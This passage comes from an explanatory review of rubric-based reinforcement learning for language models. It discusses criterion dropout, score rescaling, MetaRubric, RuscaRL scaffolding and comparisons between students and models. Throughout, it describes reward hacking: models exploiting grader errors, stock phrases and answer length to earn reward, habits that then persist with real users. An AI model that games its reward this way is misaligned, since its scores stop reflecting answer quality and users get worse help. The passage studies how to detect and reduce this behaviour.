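Lv and colleagues argue that strict gates work less well because graders are often mistaken or unsure. But strict grouping beat a plain sum on both measures in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The evidence conflicts, though the two studies used different rules. Lv and colleagues made some criteria depend on others, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* made whole groups of criteria count together. GEAR's gains are large, but the health and writing benchmarks also score answers against lists of criteria. A comparison by graders who hadn't seen a rubric would better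 test whether the answers improved.

### Changing the criteria during training

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, left a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each training step. The reward used the same criteria for every answer to a prompt, so the comparison between answers stayed fair. Leaving criteria out is meant to stop a stock phrase that satisfies one criterion from earning a reward every time.

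Without dropout, an 8-billion model's score from a stronger grader on difficult HealthBench prompts peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from its training grader climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger grader's score fell by more than 20 points from its peak. Dropout mainly slowed the decline:

| Domain | Dropout | Peak score | Average score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
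| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Stopping at the peak without dropout would have been better than training past it with dropout, especially in science. Dropout could still help developers who don't know when the peak has come, because the training reward keeps rising afterward. Checking with a stronger grader is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no grader. They have the model write answers with the rubric in the prompt, then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger models' scores.

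Dropout can't make up for a criterion that nobody wrote, because on average it rewards the same things as the full rubric, only with more variation. Near-duplicate criteria also weaken it. If two criteria both reward tidy headings and each is dropped independently half of the time, at least one remains 75% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by dropping similar criteria together. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most did worse than leaving the reward unchanged.

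Weights can also mislead when the grader gives each criterion a continuous score instead of a yes or no. Suppose it typically scores good and bad spelling 0.9 and 0.1, but good and bad arguments 0.6 and 0.4. Equal weights then give spelling four times as much influence on the ranking. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) rescaled the scores so that every criterion had the same typical gap between good and bad scores. But the share of groups that the grader ranked entirely correctly fell from 75% to 70%, partly because stretching a small gap also magnifies the errors in it. Capping how much any one criterion could contribute worked better.

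Other researchers try to fix the rubric or the way graders apply it. *MetaRubric* has the grader give an answer three scores, for fulfilling the requirement, containing the required content, and being supported by evidence, and counts only the lowest. Between stages of training, it also rewords vague criteria and puts more weight on criteria the model often fails. Compared with training on a fixed rubric, the full method raised accuracy on a set of medical research questions by 6 to 20 points and scores on difficult HealthBench prompts by about 3 points. *RubricArmor* (2026) checks the rubric for defects before training, so developers could combine it with any of the other remedies.

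### Showing the model the rubric

In ordinary rubric training, the model gets a reward but never sees the criteria, so it can't learn a behavior that never appears in its answers. To address this, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) put part of the rubric in the prompt at first and gradually withdraw it in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*. They borrowed the idea from research on scaffolding, the temporary help a teacher gives a learner.

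Their method, RuscaRL, shows different amounts to different answers in a group. For answer *i* out of *G*, the share of the criteria in the prompt is

(*G* − *i*)/(*G* − 1) × 1/(1 + e^(α(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *t* is how far training has progressed, *t*₀ is the point at which the help has halved, and α sets how quickly it fades. In a group of eight, the first answer starts with nearly the whole rubric, the fourth with about four-sevenths of it and the last with none. The algorithm then adjusts the model as if it had written every answer without help, so that it learns to write such answers unprompted. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) describes a later method that gives and withdraws this help according to the weaknesses the model shows.

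Zhou and colleagues report that RuscaRL brought a 30-billion-parameter model level with OpenAI's o3 on 500 HealthBench prompts. But the reward was still a weighted sum, and showing a model the criteria doesn't stop it from collecting points on the easy ones. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, RuscaRL had almost the same appropriateness as ordinary training (26.7 against 26.0) and the same coverage. Lv and colleagues raised RuscaRL's HealthBench score on the 7-billion-parameter model from 58.2 to 65.7 by replacing the weighted sum with GEAR. Showing a model the rubric helps it find high-scoring answers, so it is most useful when the reward is already good.

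### Is the model like a student?

RuscaRL is the closest of these methods to a classroom, where students can read the rubric, plan with it and ask what it means. A model in ordinary training is more like a student who gets hundreds of marks without comments and has to work out what earns them. The student might never realise that a criterion was about clear referrals, but could well notice that longer answers score higher. The model can also find grading mistakes that neither the rubric's author nor the grader's developer knows about.

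A model also gets far more practice than a student, who might write four essays for the same rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, each model wrote eight answers to each of 64 prompts at every one of 300 steps, or 153,600 scored answers in total. A loophole that one student in a thousand would notice is likely to appear in that many attempts, and training makes whatever earned the reward more common.

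Students also have reasons to write well that don't depend on the score, such as wanting to persuade the council to open the library. This stage of a model's training optimises only the reward, apart from any penalty for drifting away from the original model. And a student who learns a formula for a test can drop it afterwards, while a model keeps its new habits when people ask it real questions, so the parent who writes "My baby has a fever" gets the 11,000-character answer even though no rubric is being applied.
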